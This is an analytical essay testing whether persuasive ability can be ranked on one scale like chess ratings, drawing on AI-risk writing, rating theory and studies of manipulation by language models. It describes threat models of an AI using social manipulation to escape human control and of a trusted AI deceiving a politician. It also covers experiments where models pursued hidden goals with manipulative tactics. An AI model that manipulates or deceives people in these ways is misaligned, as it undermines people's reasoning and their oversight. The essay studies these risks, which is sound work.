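# Does persuasive ability form a single scale, as strength at chess does?

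## The assumption that persuaders can be ranked like chess players

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in it because a system that can only send text or speech could still act on the world through the people who read or hear it. They tend to treat persuasive ability as a quantity. They assume that one system can have more of it than another and that a future system will have more than any human, and none of them specifies an upper limit.

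Chess is the natural model for a single scale of ability. Each player has an Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. The same scale covers beginners, grandmasters and the programs that long ago surpassed the best humans. If persuasive ability worked the same way, a better persuader would do at least as well as a worse one with every target (the person or group being persuaded) and on every topic. This comparison combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Testing them first requires a definition of persuasion, because writers use the word for quite different things.

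### What writers count as persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, limits its scope to the direct communication of information and opinions, which is what the experiments it discusses measure. It leaves out cases such as an AI that runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the site of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, also defines persuasion narrowly, as directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. The talk distinguishes this from deception, which is deliberately and strategically misinforming users, and from relationship-seeking, which is producing output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. A model could be strong at one of these and weak at another, and a single score for "influence" would hide the difference.

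*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses the term much more broadly. There it means "a loose family of abilities" for getting people to do what the persuader wants. Linch explicitly includes deception, along with mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies or religions.

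One commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, came to accept an even wider definition of "super persuasion". For a year and a half, this person had thought the term made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. Then a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception count as well, and the commenter dropped the objection, adding that the term misleads outsiders, who think of ordinary talking. The commenter changed their mind because of the wider definition, without any new evidence about how people respond to words.

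Persuading by trade, as in bribery, or by threat, as in blackmail, depends on what the persuader owns or controls. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post that tries to grade how persuasive an AI could become, observes that human persuasion is often a quid pro quo. A mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car and an employer can offer money and status, but intelligence alone supplies none of these. A commenter on another post, *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, adds that bribery does not scale because whoever pays the bribes has limited money. If persuasion includes bribery and blackmail, a ranking of persuaders is partly a ranking of wealth and leverage, and two equally eloquent speakers could land far apart on it. An experiment in which an AI argues about policy over text provides evidence about persuasion through talk, but little evidence about a system that bribes and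 threatens. The word "persuasion" is best kept for changing people by communicating with them, with deception, trade and threats named wherever a claim depends on them.

### Where the ranking appears

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to gain control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action. A system has this superpower only if its skill is high compared with that of the agents around it, including the people it wants to influence.

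Bostrom only partly makes the chess assumption. In the same chapter, he considers measuring a superintelligence by IQ or something like an Elo rating, but decides that such a score would reveal little about what the system could do in the world, so he lists tasks instead. Within each task, however, he still relies on a scale, since a system has a superpower once it excels "sufficiently". In an earlier chapter, he imagines a country with an almost magical technological lead, then one with an even greater lead, which might get its rivals to disarm by persuading most of their populations with a superbly designed propaganda campaign. In that passage, persuasive power increases with technology, with no suggestion of a limit.

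The best-known forecast is by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a post of 25 October 2023, which Tadepalli reproduces, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", with some very strange outcomes to follow. Altman treats persuasion and general intelligence as two scales, each with a human level, and predicts that AI will pass the human level in persuasion first. Elon Musk made a blunter forecast on 19 October 2026, that many people, possibly including himself, will get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". In video games, being "one-shotted" means losing to a single blow.

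Altman's worry had changed by 2025. In a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a model that the whole world talks to and that subtly and unintentionally convinces people of something. The danger in that scenario comes mostly from the model's reach. The model would need no unusual skill with any one person, so its rank among persuaders would be a poor guide to the danger. Cowen, speaking as a professor, replied that people are pretty hard to persuade.

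The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that an AI could be much more persuasive than the best humans. In *AI 92 behind the curve* (2024), he recounts a frustrating conversation with people who thought humans were already close to the "persuasion possibilities frontier", meaning that nobody could become much better at convincing others, at least of things against their interests. Mowshowitz found this absurd. He would start with a system that imitates the best human persuaders, who demonstrably exist, and add the ability to read every signal the target gives off, unlimited time to think, a store of knowledge and freedom from emotional mistakes. The system would also search ahead through the conversation, as game-playing programs do, by testing possible lines on simulated humans. The result, he argues, would be a "persuasion monster".

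This is a good argument that a system could persuade better than the best humans, because each addition should help, but it doesn't show how much better. Search is powerful in chess because the rules fix what position follows each move, whereas a search through a conversation is only as good as its simulation of the human's replies. The argument also starts from imitations of several persuaders and assumes that their talents combine in one system. The term "production possibilities frontier", borrowed from economics, also fits slightly awkwardly with the idea of a single ranking. It refers to a curve of trade-offs, along which more of one good means less of another, so no point is simply the top. Humans could be far inside such a frontier even if persuaders had no single order.

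Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ranked historical persuaders by level in a reply to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, which a reader copied out under Mowshowitz's post. Nostalgebraist had doubted that an AI could outdo history's best cult founders. It might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but hardly a super-Hubbard who could win over people with no taste for cults. Alexander replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks an ability stops at the highest level yet seen, and that Hubbard was not the highest. He ranked Hitler above Hubbard, since Hitler joined a party of fifty-five members and by Alexander's count was dictator of Germany about ten years later. He ranked Muhammad above Hitler, calling him not manipulative but a supreme genius at creating movements, who began by converting his family and friends and died the ruler of Arabia.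 Alexander thinks people should worry about the level above Muhammad.

The ladder ranks leaders by the size of their following, which is some evidence of skill but a poor measure of it. No two of these leaders worked on the same audience, so we can't tell from history whether Hitler could have founded Scientology, or Hubbard taken over a party in Munich. Two of the three also commanded armies, and a following that grows by conquest owes something to force. Alexander anticipates the objection that Hitler exploited racism and discontent that were already present. He answers that racism and discontent have always been everywhere, but there has been only one Hitler. But luck could explain that rarity as well as talent does, since a rise like Hitler's may need an uncommon match of person and moment.

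*Levels of superpersuasion* leans towards that second reading. It suggests that the most notorious charismatic leaders were largely products of their situation. Its most instructive example is the healer Rasputin, whose hold over the last Russian tsar and tsarina rested on their belief that he could help their haemophiliac son, and on the tsarina's isolation as a foreigner at court. Others around them were not taken in, and some murdered him. It is unclear where a single scale would place someone who captivated two people and repelled those around them.

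Linch also ranks persuasion, using four tiers that Linch calls crude: the median human, the median professional, the human peak and superhuman persuasion. Linch places current AI somewhere between the first two. The peak tier includes specialists in different kinds of persuasion, such as top comedians for comedy, Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai for diplomacy, Bill Clinton for political conversation in person, and Donald Trump for television and tweets. Linch does not rank them against one another, and would call a system superhuman if it were meaningfully better in several important dimensions. Broad tiers like these can be ranked even if nobody can say whether Clinton or Kissinger was the better persuader.

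### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their pieces, it runs as follows:

1. All persuaders stand in one order, and whoever stands higher does at least as well with every target and topic.
2. Greater general capability moves a system up that order.
3. The best humans stand far from the top.
4. Nothing in the target, or in the channel through which the persuader reaches the target, caps the result.

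The conclusion is that an arbitrarily capable persuader is conceivable, that is, a persuader who could get nearly any result from nearly any target.

Alexander's ladder relies on the first and third premises. Mowshowitz argues for the third and relies partly on the second, since most of the advantages on the list (more time, more knowledge, better search) are general. Bostrom supports the second premise indirectly. According to the reading-group guide, an AI skilled at AI research might use that skill to build its own social skills, so a system that starts as a poor persuader might improve. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence beside a human to a human beside a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant beside a mouse.

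Altman's forecast fits the second premise less well than it first appears to. If persuasion can become superhuman well before general intelligence does, then something other than general intelligence is improving it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* makes the opposite forecast, that superhuman mathematics should arrive long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter reasons that persuading other humans has long affected reproductive success, so evolution has heavily optimised the human mind for persuasion but not for mathematics, and the best humans are therefore nearer the upper limit in persuasion. The commenter then becomes less sure, noting that language models already write good arguments of the kind lawyers make before the US Supreme Court. Neither forecast rests on a measurement of how far the best humans are from the upper limit, which the third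 premise needs.

Few people state the fourth premise, that nothing caps the result. They describe ever better persuaders and mention no cap. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes, rejects the premise, saying that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don’t work that way." The post makes the same point with chess. A program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces, and a superhuman persuader limited to five hundred words may be in a similar position. So even in chess, where a single scale is most convincing, a higher rating doesn't guarantee a win once the conditions change.

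### From conceivable to likely, and from weak to strong

Taken literally, the conclusion claims very little, because something is conceivable if its description contains no contradiction. A novelist can describe an irresistible speaker without any of the four premises. Such a speaker is possible, in the sense that matters here, if it could exist given the minds and channels that actually exist, and likely if the way people build AI will probably produce one.

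The top level in *Levels of superpersuasion*, arbitrary behavioural control, shows how wide the first of these gaps can be. Every action your body can perform must have some brain state that leads to it, so total control by words or sounds is conceivable. It is possible only if someone could work out which state is needed and text or audio could bring that state about. *Levels of superpersuasion* describes this as very unlikely and sets the plausible limit at a persuader as good as the most charismatic leaders in history who can address a great many people individually. Mowshowitz makes a claim about possibility. He says the persuasion monster "has to be there" somewhere, but leaves open when it arrives relative to other abilities. Altman's claim is about what is likely and in what order events will happen. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

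The conclusion also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that an AI could persuade better than the best human persuaders at a stated task, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems already do so in conversation. This form needs very little of the four-premise argument. A stated task fixes the target, the topic and the measure, and anyone can rank persuaders on a single measure, so the first premise is unnecessary. The weak form can still hold if persuasive ability has a cap, as long as the cap is above the best human. The third premise then only has to claim that there is some room above the best human. Developers could use that room by improving a system's general capability or by training it specifically to persuade.

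The strong form of the assumption is that an arbitrarily capable persuader could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything. This requires the fourth premise, because the first three alone could describe a game like noughts and crosses, in which a perfect player tops every ranking but only draws against a careful child. It also requires a much stronger version of the third premise, in which the room for improvement above the best humans extends to achieving almost any result with almost any target.

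People on both sides confuse the two. One believer in superhuman persuasion complained on LessWrong that sceptics take it to mean persuading anyone of anything, and so reject the modest claim by refuting the extreme one. The opposite mistake is at least as tempting. A reader sees that an AI beat skilled humans at a stated task and concludes that it could talk its way past any guard.

Some of the more careful people who worry about AI persuasion defend an intermediate claim. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, argues that a very capable AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal adviser, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Its central example is a busy politician whose AI has repeatedly been right, and whose staff, briefings and mail also pass through AI systems. A false claim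 would then look like all the true ones. The author thinks the usual image of a salesman at work is mistaken, because the politician has every incentive to trust the AI and may never look for the lie. This scenario relies on deception, so it uses a wider definition of persuasion than talk alone. It also doesn't require the first or fourth premise, because the AI's advantage comes from its position as a trusted source, and a less capable system in the same position might do nearly as well.

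Even the strong conclusion does not strictly require the first premise, that persuasive ability forms a single scale. A persuader who succeeded with nearly everyone could exist even if nobody could rank the lesser persuaders. The premise matters because it lets people generalise. If there is a single scale, an AI's win over the best human fundraisers is some evidence of how it would do with a general or a prison guard, and a level above Muhammad is a definite one that a system could reach by improving. Without a single scale, the win is evidence only about fundraising, and each further target and topic needs its own evidence.

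## What a single scale requires, in chess and in mathematics

If you know that a player has a chess rating of 2400, you can estimate how they would do against any other rated player, including thousands they have never played. A single scale of persuasive ability would allow the same kind of generalisation. This works in chess because the results happen to fit a single scale, and results in another contest might not.

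### How an Elo rating works

Arpad Elo introduced his rating system in the late 1950s, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in the 1970s. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player who is 70 points behind, 10 to the power 70/400 is about 1.5, so the expected score is 1/2.5, or 40%. A player with a 400-point lead can expect 1/1.1, or 91%, and a player with an 800-point lead can expect 1/1.01, or 99%. In terms of odds, every 400 points of lead multiplies them by ten.

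*Science of Chess*, a series by a cognitive scientist on the chess site Lichess, explains how ratings change. After an event, the organisers subtract the player's expected score from the actual score, multiply the difference by a constant called K, and add the result to the old rating. If K is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.4 gains 12 points for a win and loses 8 for a defeat. Rating systems first used a bell curve to link ratings to results, but weaker players won more often than it predicted. Several organisations therefore use the formula above, which gives weaker players a higher expected score.

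The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. Ratings therefore have no natural zero. They are meaningful only within a pool of players who play one another, so a 1700 rating on Lichess is not equivalent to a 1700 rating from FIDE.

### What has to be true of the results

A hundred players make 4,950 pairs, so a full record of who tends to beat whom would need 4,950 numbers. The Elo system uses only a hundred, one for each player. This works only if the results are mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C.

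Imagine three rock-paper-scissors players, Rock, Paper and Scissors, who always make the choice they are named after. Rock always beats Scissors, Scissors always beats Paper and Paper always beats Rock, so each scores 50% overall and they all get the same rating. The formula therefore predicts an even contest between any two of them, although every result is certain. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) use this case in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to show that ratings can have no predictive power. No other three ratings would predict the results either, because Rock's would have to be higher than Scissors', Scissors' higher than Paper's, and Paper's higher than Rock's. They also point out that the mix of players can inflate a rating. If ten more players who always choose scissors join the pool, Rock gets the highest rating without having improved.

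Real programs can behave like this too. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with a rival program called Zen. One version relied on a network that judges positions and the other on a network that suggests moves. The position-judging version beat the move-suggesting version in 70% of games, the move-suggesting version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues added two numbers for each program, which in effect described its style, they predicted the right favourite in all three.

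They also state exactly when Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results. Write p_AB for the probability that A beats B. Then for any three players

log(p_AB/p_BA) + log(p_BC/p_CB) + log(p_CA/p_AC) = 0

Under Elo, if A beats B at odds of 10 to 1, and B beats C at 10 to 1, then A must beat C at exactly 100 to 1. This is a stronger condition than transitivity, which only requires A to be the favourite against C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can rank players in the wrong order when their results are transitive but don't meet the stronger condition. Suppose the first of three players beats each of the others 55% of the time, while the second beats the third 95% of the time. These results are transitive, and the first player is the favourite against both others. But the second player's average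 win rate is 70% and the first's is only 55%, so the second gets the higher rating.

This example matters more for persuasion than rock-paper-scissors does, because persuaders seldom compete head to head. They are compared by how well they do with third parties, and in the example the second player does far better than the first against the third. So even when results contain no cycles, a higher-ranked persuader can do worse than a lower-ranked one with some targets, which a single scale rules out.

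### Yudkowsky's defence of the scale

Chess doesn't perfectly meet the strict conditions either, but its ratings are plainly useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, explains why in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a satirical dialogue from November 2025. Mr Humman, a decent player at a small-town club, says he has a 40% chance of beating a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa looks up the title and finds that it requires a rating of 2400, so Humman is claiming to be a 2330 player, which he is not. Humman replies that no single number can sum up a style of play. He says some players are better at forks (attacking two pieces at once) and others at skewers (attacking a piece that must move and expose the one behind it), so nobody in what he calls the top tier is really better than anybody else.

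Tessa agrees that the skills are separate. She thinks a rating requires only that comparisons between clearly unequal players are "mostly transitive most of the time", not that a single number in the player's head determines how they play. Those comparisons are in fact mostly transitive, though they might not have been. To explain this, she imagines every possible position on the board, each with a small arrow that shows how much better one player's likely move is than the other's. About nine in ten arrows point towards the stronger player, and the rest point towards the weaker one. Weighted by how often the positions come up, they add up to one big arrow, which is the rating difference. The small arrows mostly point the same way because they have common causes, such as talent and practice. Someone with more of each will probably be better at both forks and skewers.

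This is a convincing answer to Humman. It also suggests checking, in other fields, whether the small advantages share causes and whether those causes push in the same direction everywhere. Yudkowsky's chess master limits his claim to chess. He tells Humman that Humman must know a great many things he doesn't, "but not in the realm of chess", which he calls a smaller universe where one player can simply be better than another.

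The second half of the dialogue moves from chess to intelligence in general, where the argument is weaker. Humman objects that intelligence is not a single line, and Tessa asks whether he is then no smarter than a squirrel. Her reply shows that some minds are smarter than others, but not that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Humans would also rank above squirrels in a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked because each is better at something.

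One commenter on the dialogue asked why a move could not be good against cautious positional players and bad against tactical ones, which would make the direction of Tessa's arrows depend on the opponent. Another pointed out that two players picked at random usually differ so much in skill that style hardly matters, but that style can decide the result between near-equals. The best players are near-equals, and different people lead in classical chess, fast chess and Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. If an AI system and an excellent human persuader were close on average, style could decide between them in the same way.

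### Cycles in real games

Researchers can measure how common cycles are and where on the scale they occur. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people play have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest around the middle, where many styles counter each other. It narrows towards the strongest play and also towards the weakest, since few strategies lose to everything.

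To measure the width, they first find the mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium. The strategies in it form the first cluster. They then remove that cluster, find the equilibrium of the remaining strategies, and repeat until none are left. A big cluster contains many strategies that can't be ranked in a simple order. They applied the method to nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a small version of Go, with roughly a thousand programs of varying strength for each game they sampled. All nine showed the spinning-top shape.

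Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that games like Go contain enormous cycles, including one of at least 2^1000 strategies in Go. Each player can use its early moves as a code to identify itself, then win or lose on purpose to match any chosen table of results, including a cyclic one. Nobody plays like that, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary games. But it shows that the rules alone do not guarantee the order in chess and Go, which comes from the strategies people actually use.

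They attribute the spinning top to how people choose their games. A game holds people's interest if practice makes them better and there are several styles to try. Games that theorists invented for other reasons can look quite different. In Blotto, two commanders each divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. The clusters in Blotto keep growing at higher levels of play, because a strong player has to mix more and more strategies to stay unpredictable. Nobody selected persuasion for being a satisfying test of skill, so there is no reason to presume it has the same shape as chess. Two campaigns dividing fixed budgets among the same swing districts, for example, are playing something rather like Blotto.

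In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) gathered more than a billion human games from two online servers, sorted the players into rating bands, and looked for cycles among the bands. They found most of the cycles between 1300 and 1700, where most players also are, and fewer towards either end. They suggest that this is one reason players get stuck at that level, since they have to learn answers to many styles before they can move up. However, where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result that Elo ratings predict, and Elo predictions contain no cycles. Games are scarcest at the extremes, so this may partly explain why they found fewer cycles there. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

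### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

If cycles become rarer as skill increases, results among the strongest players should be close to transitive, and a superhuman program should reliably beat a weak one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they produced an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move.

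The opposing program does not play Go well, and human amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring when KataGo fails to detect the danger. So the program beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the program. The same trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

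KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. A new attacker, adapted from the old one, won 56% of its games against the strengthened KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The second defence was nine rounds of training, in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist each attack. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when KataGo searched fewer positions per move. The third defence, a different type of neural network, did not remove the weakness either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which amateurs handle easily.

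KataGo's rating still predicts how it will do against people who play normal Go, but a high rating gives no assurance about the worst case. A specialist with a poor overall record may beat the champion, so a persuader's average rank could badly understate what it can do with one particular target. The attackers in Go had an unusual advantage, however, because they could play against a frozen copy of the victim as often as they liked and see how it would respond to any position. Nobody can rehearse on a frozen copy of a person, though the "persuasion monster" that Mowshowitz imagines, which tests its lines on simulated humans, would need something close to one.

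### A scale can have a top

A consistent ranking can still have a highest possible level. Chess is finite and both players see the whole board, so in principle one could start from the final positions and work backwards to label every position as a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A player who never makes a move that worsens the label plays perfectly, and no opponent, however intelligent, can get a better result against them than another perfect player would. Nobody has carried out this calculation for the starting position, but most experts expect it to be a draw.

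ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, following the chess journalist Frederic Friedel, argues that chess ratings have a ceiling. Once a program is strong enough to find and keep the draw, no stronger program can beat it, so ratings level off as play approaches perfection. Friedel puts the ceiling at around 4000.

There are signs that the best chess is getting close. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of drawn games at up to 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among the top programs. All twelve classical games in the 2018 world championship match were draws. Glickman's *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top players in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and may consult computers, end in draws. In 149,731 correspondence games between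 players rated exactly 50 points apart, he found that draws were steadily more common among stronger players. Ratings at the top had stagnated, and in 2023 the correspondence federation replaced its Elo-based system with one that Glickman designed.

Frequent draws keep rating differences small. If two players draw 95% of their games and one of them wins all the rest, the winner scores 52.5%, a rating lead of only about 17 points. Yet the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. A 44-point lead means a score of about 56%, which is impossible if more than about 87% of the games are drawn, so at least some of their tests must have produced fewer draws than top programs usually do. Draw rates vary with the openings and time limits that testers choose, so the rating gap between two programs depends partly on the test conditions.

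Even without draws, a rising rating brings less and less against any given opponent:

| Rating lead | Expected score | Points dropped in 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 909 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 1 |

Increasing a player's rating lead from 800 to 1,600 is as large a step as increasing it from 0 to 800, but it adds less than one point per hundred games. A rating could keep rising as long as stronger opponents kept appearing, while the success rate against a fixed opponent rose only from 99% towards 100%. The meaning of a steady rise in a persuasion score therefore depends on whether the score can grow without limit, as a rating can, or is a share of people, which cannot exceed 100%.

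A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue described two chess programs that know whether each position is a theoretical win, draw or loss, and never make a move that worsens that result. The first chooses the safe moves that humans find hardest to answer, and it beats every human. The second offers a draw as soon as the position is a theoretical draw and, if the opponent refuses, steers towards positions where mistakes are unlikely. The commenter suggests that the second program, despite playing perfectly, might never reach a rating of 1000 on a popular chess site. Perfect play guarantees a minimum result against the best possible defence, but doing well against fallible opponents takes a different skill, knowing which mistakes they tend to make. Persuaders need that skill because they deal only with fallible people.

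### Mathematics as a ladder of problems

A scale for mathematics differs from one for chess because solvers face problems instead of each other. Balduzzi and colleagues treat this case alongside games. A single scale fits perfectly if every score equals the solver's skill minus the problem's difficulty, because then all solvers find the same problems hard, and a better solver outscores a worse one by the same amount on every problem.

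When answers are simply right or wrong, as in mathematics, a single scale requires that a stronger solver can do every problem a weaker solver can. The problems can then be ordered from easy to hard so that each solver gets everything right up to some point and nothing beyond it. This pattern fails if a geometer and a number theorist can each solve even one problem that the other cannot. Such cases are common among professional mathematicians, who specialise. But over wide gaps in ability the pattern holds almost completely. A good research mathematician can do almost everything that a good school pupil can, so it is reasonable to call the mathematician better at mathematics without naming a topic.

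AI systems have progressed very quickly to harder mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI divides FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard problems, into tiers of difficulty. When the hardest, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

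A score like 97.6% is still an average, and averages can hide crossovers. Balduzzi and colleagues reweighted the results from Atari video games, another standard test of AI, so that adding near-copies of a game would not change the result. Under that weighting, humans tied with the best programs of 2018, which suggested that those programs were not yet better than humans overall. The choice of tasks had affected the ranking. Establishing nesting therefore requires comparing results problem by problem. At 97.6%, however, there is hardly any room for crossovers within the test, because a rival could be ahead only on the few problems that the leader missed.

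A solver can also saturate a test without reaching the top of the subject. Mathematics has no hardest problem, and so no equivalent of perfect play in chess. The work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing implies that there is no general formula for calculating, from the length of a theorem, how long its shortest proof might be. Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs, and there will always be theorems that a solver with limited time can't prove. Mathematics is therefore a better model than chess for the idea that ability can keep growing indefinitely.

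Mathematical ability can be ranked reliably because people can check the answers. FrontierMath problems have definite solutions, so a program can compare an answer with the correct one. For full proofs, software such as Lean can verify every step of an argument written in a formal language. A faulty proof fails, however appealing it is and whoever wrote it. These checks keep the judges' taste out of the ranking and give developers a clear signal to train on.

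### What persuasion lacks

In chess, the board, the pieces and the aim are fixed, and organisers keep separate ratings even for different time limits. Persuasion covers settings as different as a five-minute phone call about a donation, a speech to a jury and a year of letters to one reader. The persuader may be free to lie or required to tell the truth, and may be a stranger to the target or someone they know. A rating would have to belong to one of these settings, and the open question is whether it would carry over to the others.

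Persuaders also lack common opponents. Two chess players who have never met can be compared through opponents they share, but two persuaders usually can't share a target, because hearing the first changes the person and the change can't be undone. Experimenters instead assign different people at random to each persuader and compare the group averages, often as a shift in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages are sound, but, as in the rock-paper-scissors pool, the ranking can depend on who is in the group. Suppose one persuader shifts people under forty by 15 points and older people by 5, while another does the reverse. In an evenly mixed group they tie at 10. If 70% of the group is under forty, the first wins by 12 points to 8, and if 70% is over forty, the second wins by the same margin.

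Two persuaders can compete directly by arguing opposite sides before the same audience, and one could fit Elo ratings to the verdicts, but those ratings would describe the speakers together with that audience. In chess, whether a move keeps or loses a win depends on the position, so most of Tessa's arrows have a direction that doesn't depend on who is watching. Some advantages in persuasion, such as knowing the subject or expressing oneself clearly, probably work this way too. Others can help with one listener and hurt with another, as when a joke wins over one juror and offends the next, and more talent or practice doesn't automatically make all of these point the same way.

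People also disagree about what counts as a win in persuasion, whereas both players in a chess game accept that checkmate decides it. A persuader might succeed by changing what someone says at the end of a conversation, what they believe a month later, or what they do with their money or their vote. A persuader who gets people to agree reluctantly may rank highest on the first measure and lowest on the second. Researchers can rank persuaders by any one measure, but the rankings from different measures need not agree.

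Finally, persuasion has no counterpart to a checkable proof. Lean can verify a proof, but the only way to verify that a message persuades is to try it on people. Experimenters can measure the outcome, for example by observing whether a target donated, but the same message may succeed with one person and fail with another without either having made a mistake.

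## Whether persuaders keep the same order across topics and audiences

Persuasive ability can form a single scale even if some audiences are harder to persuade than others. Suppose one persuader wins over 60% of students and 30% of judges, and another wins over 40% of students and 10% of judges. The judges are harder for both to persuade, but the first persuader does better with each group, so the order stays the same. Only a reversal of order would refute a single scale, where one persuader does better with one audience or topic and the other does better with a different one.

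A change in the size of the lead isn't enough to show that the order changes. In this example, the first persuader leads by 20 percentage points with both the students and the judges. Measured in odds, the lead is larger with the judges, where the first persuader's odds of success are 3.9 times the second's, compared with 2.25 times with the students. Whether the size of the lead varies with the audience therefore depends partly on the units, but the first persuader is ahead with both audiences in any units.

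*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a gap in persuasiveness between true and false claims that changed with the audience but did not reverse. When language models argued with people who were unsure of the answer, true and false claims were equally persuasive. With people who were already confident of the truth, false claims were less persuasive than true ones.

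### How one set of results can produce two rankings

When reversals do occur, the overall ranking depends on how one adds up the results. Here are invented success rates for three persuaders with three audiences:

| Persuader | Audience 1 | Audience 2 | Audience 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30.0% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 15% | 28.3% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25.0% |

A has the best average, followed by B and then C. The order changes to B, C, A when the persuaders are compared two at a time by the number of audiences each one wins. B and C each beat A with audiences 2 and 3, and B beats C with audiences 1 and 2.

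Both calculations are correct. A's large lead with one audience raises its average, but the size of a lead doesn't affect the count. The average also depends on the mix of audiences. If one audience gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the specialist in that audience comes first, whether that is A (37.5%), B (33.8%) or C (28.8%). Under the strict definition of a single scale, none of the three pairs can be ranked.

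Chance can also make two persuaders appear to switch order between audiences. If both succeed with 30% of every audience, and experimenters test each of them on 200 people per audience, the measured difference between them will have a standard error of about 4.6 points. One could easily lead by five points with one audience and trail by five with the next. A reversal is therefore convincing only if each persuader has a clear lead with one of the audiences.

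### Google DeepMind's study of three subjects in three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine Google DeepMind experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, but they count any change in what people believed or did as success, whether the model used good arguments or tricks.

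Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then turned over cards with one-sided information. The rest chatted with an AI model that had a hidden goal, and the researchers had also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of them. All participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake some real bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

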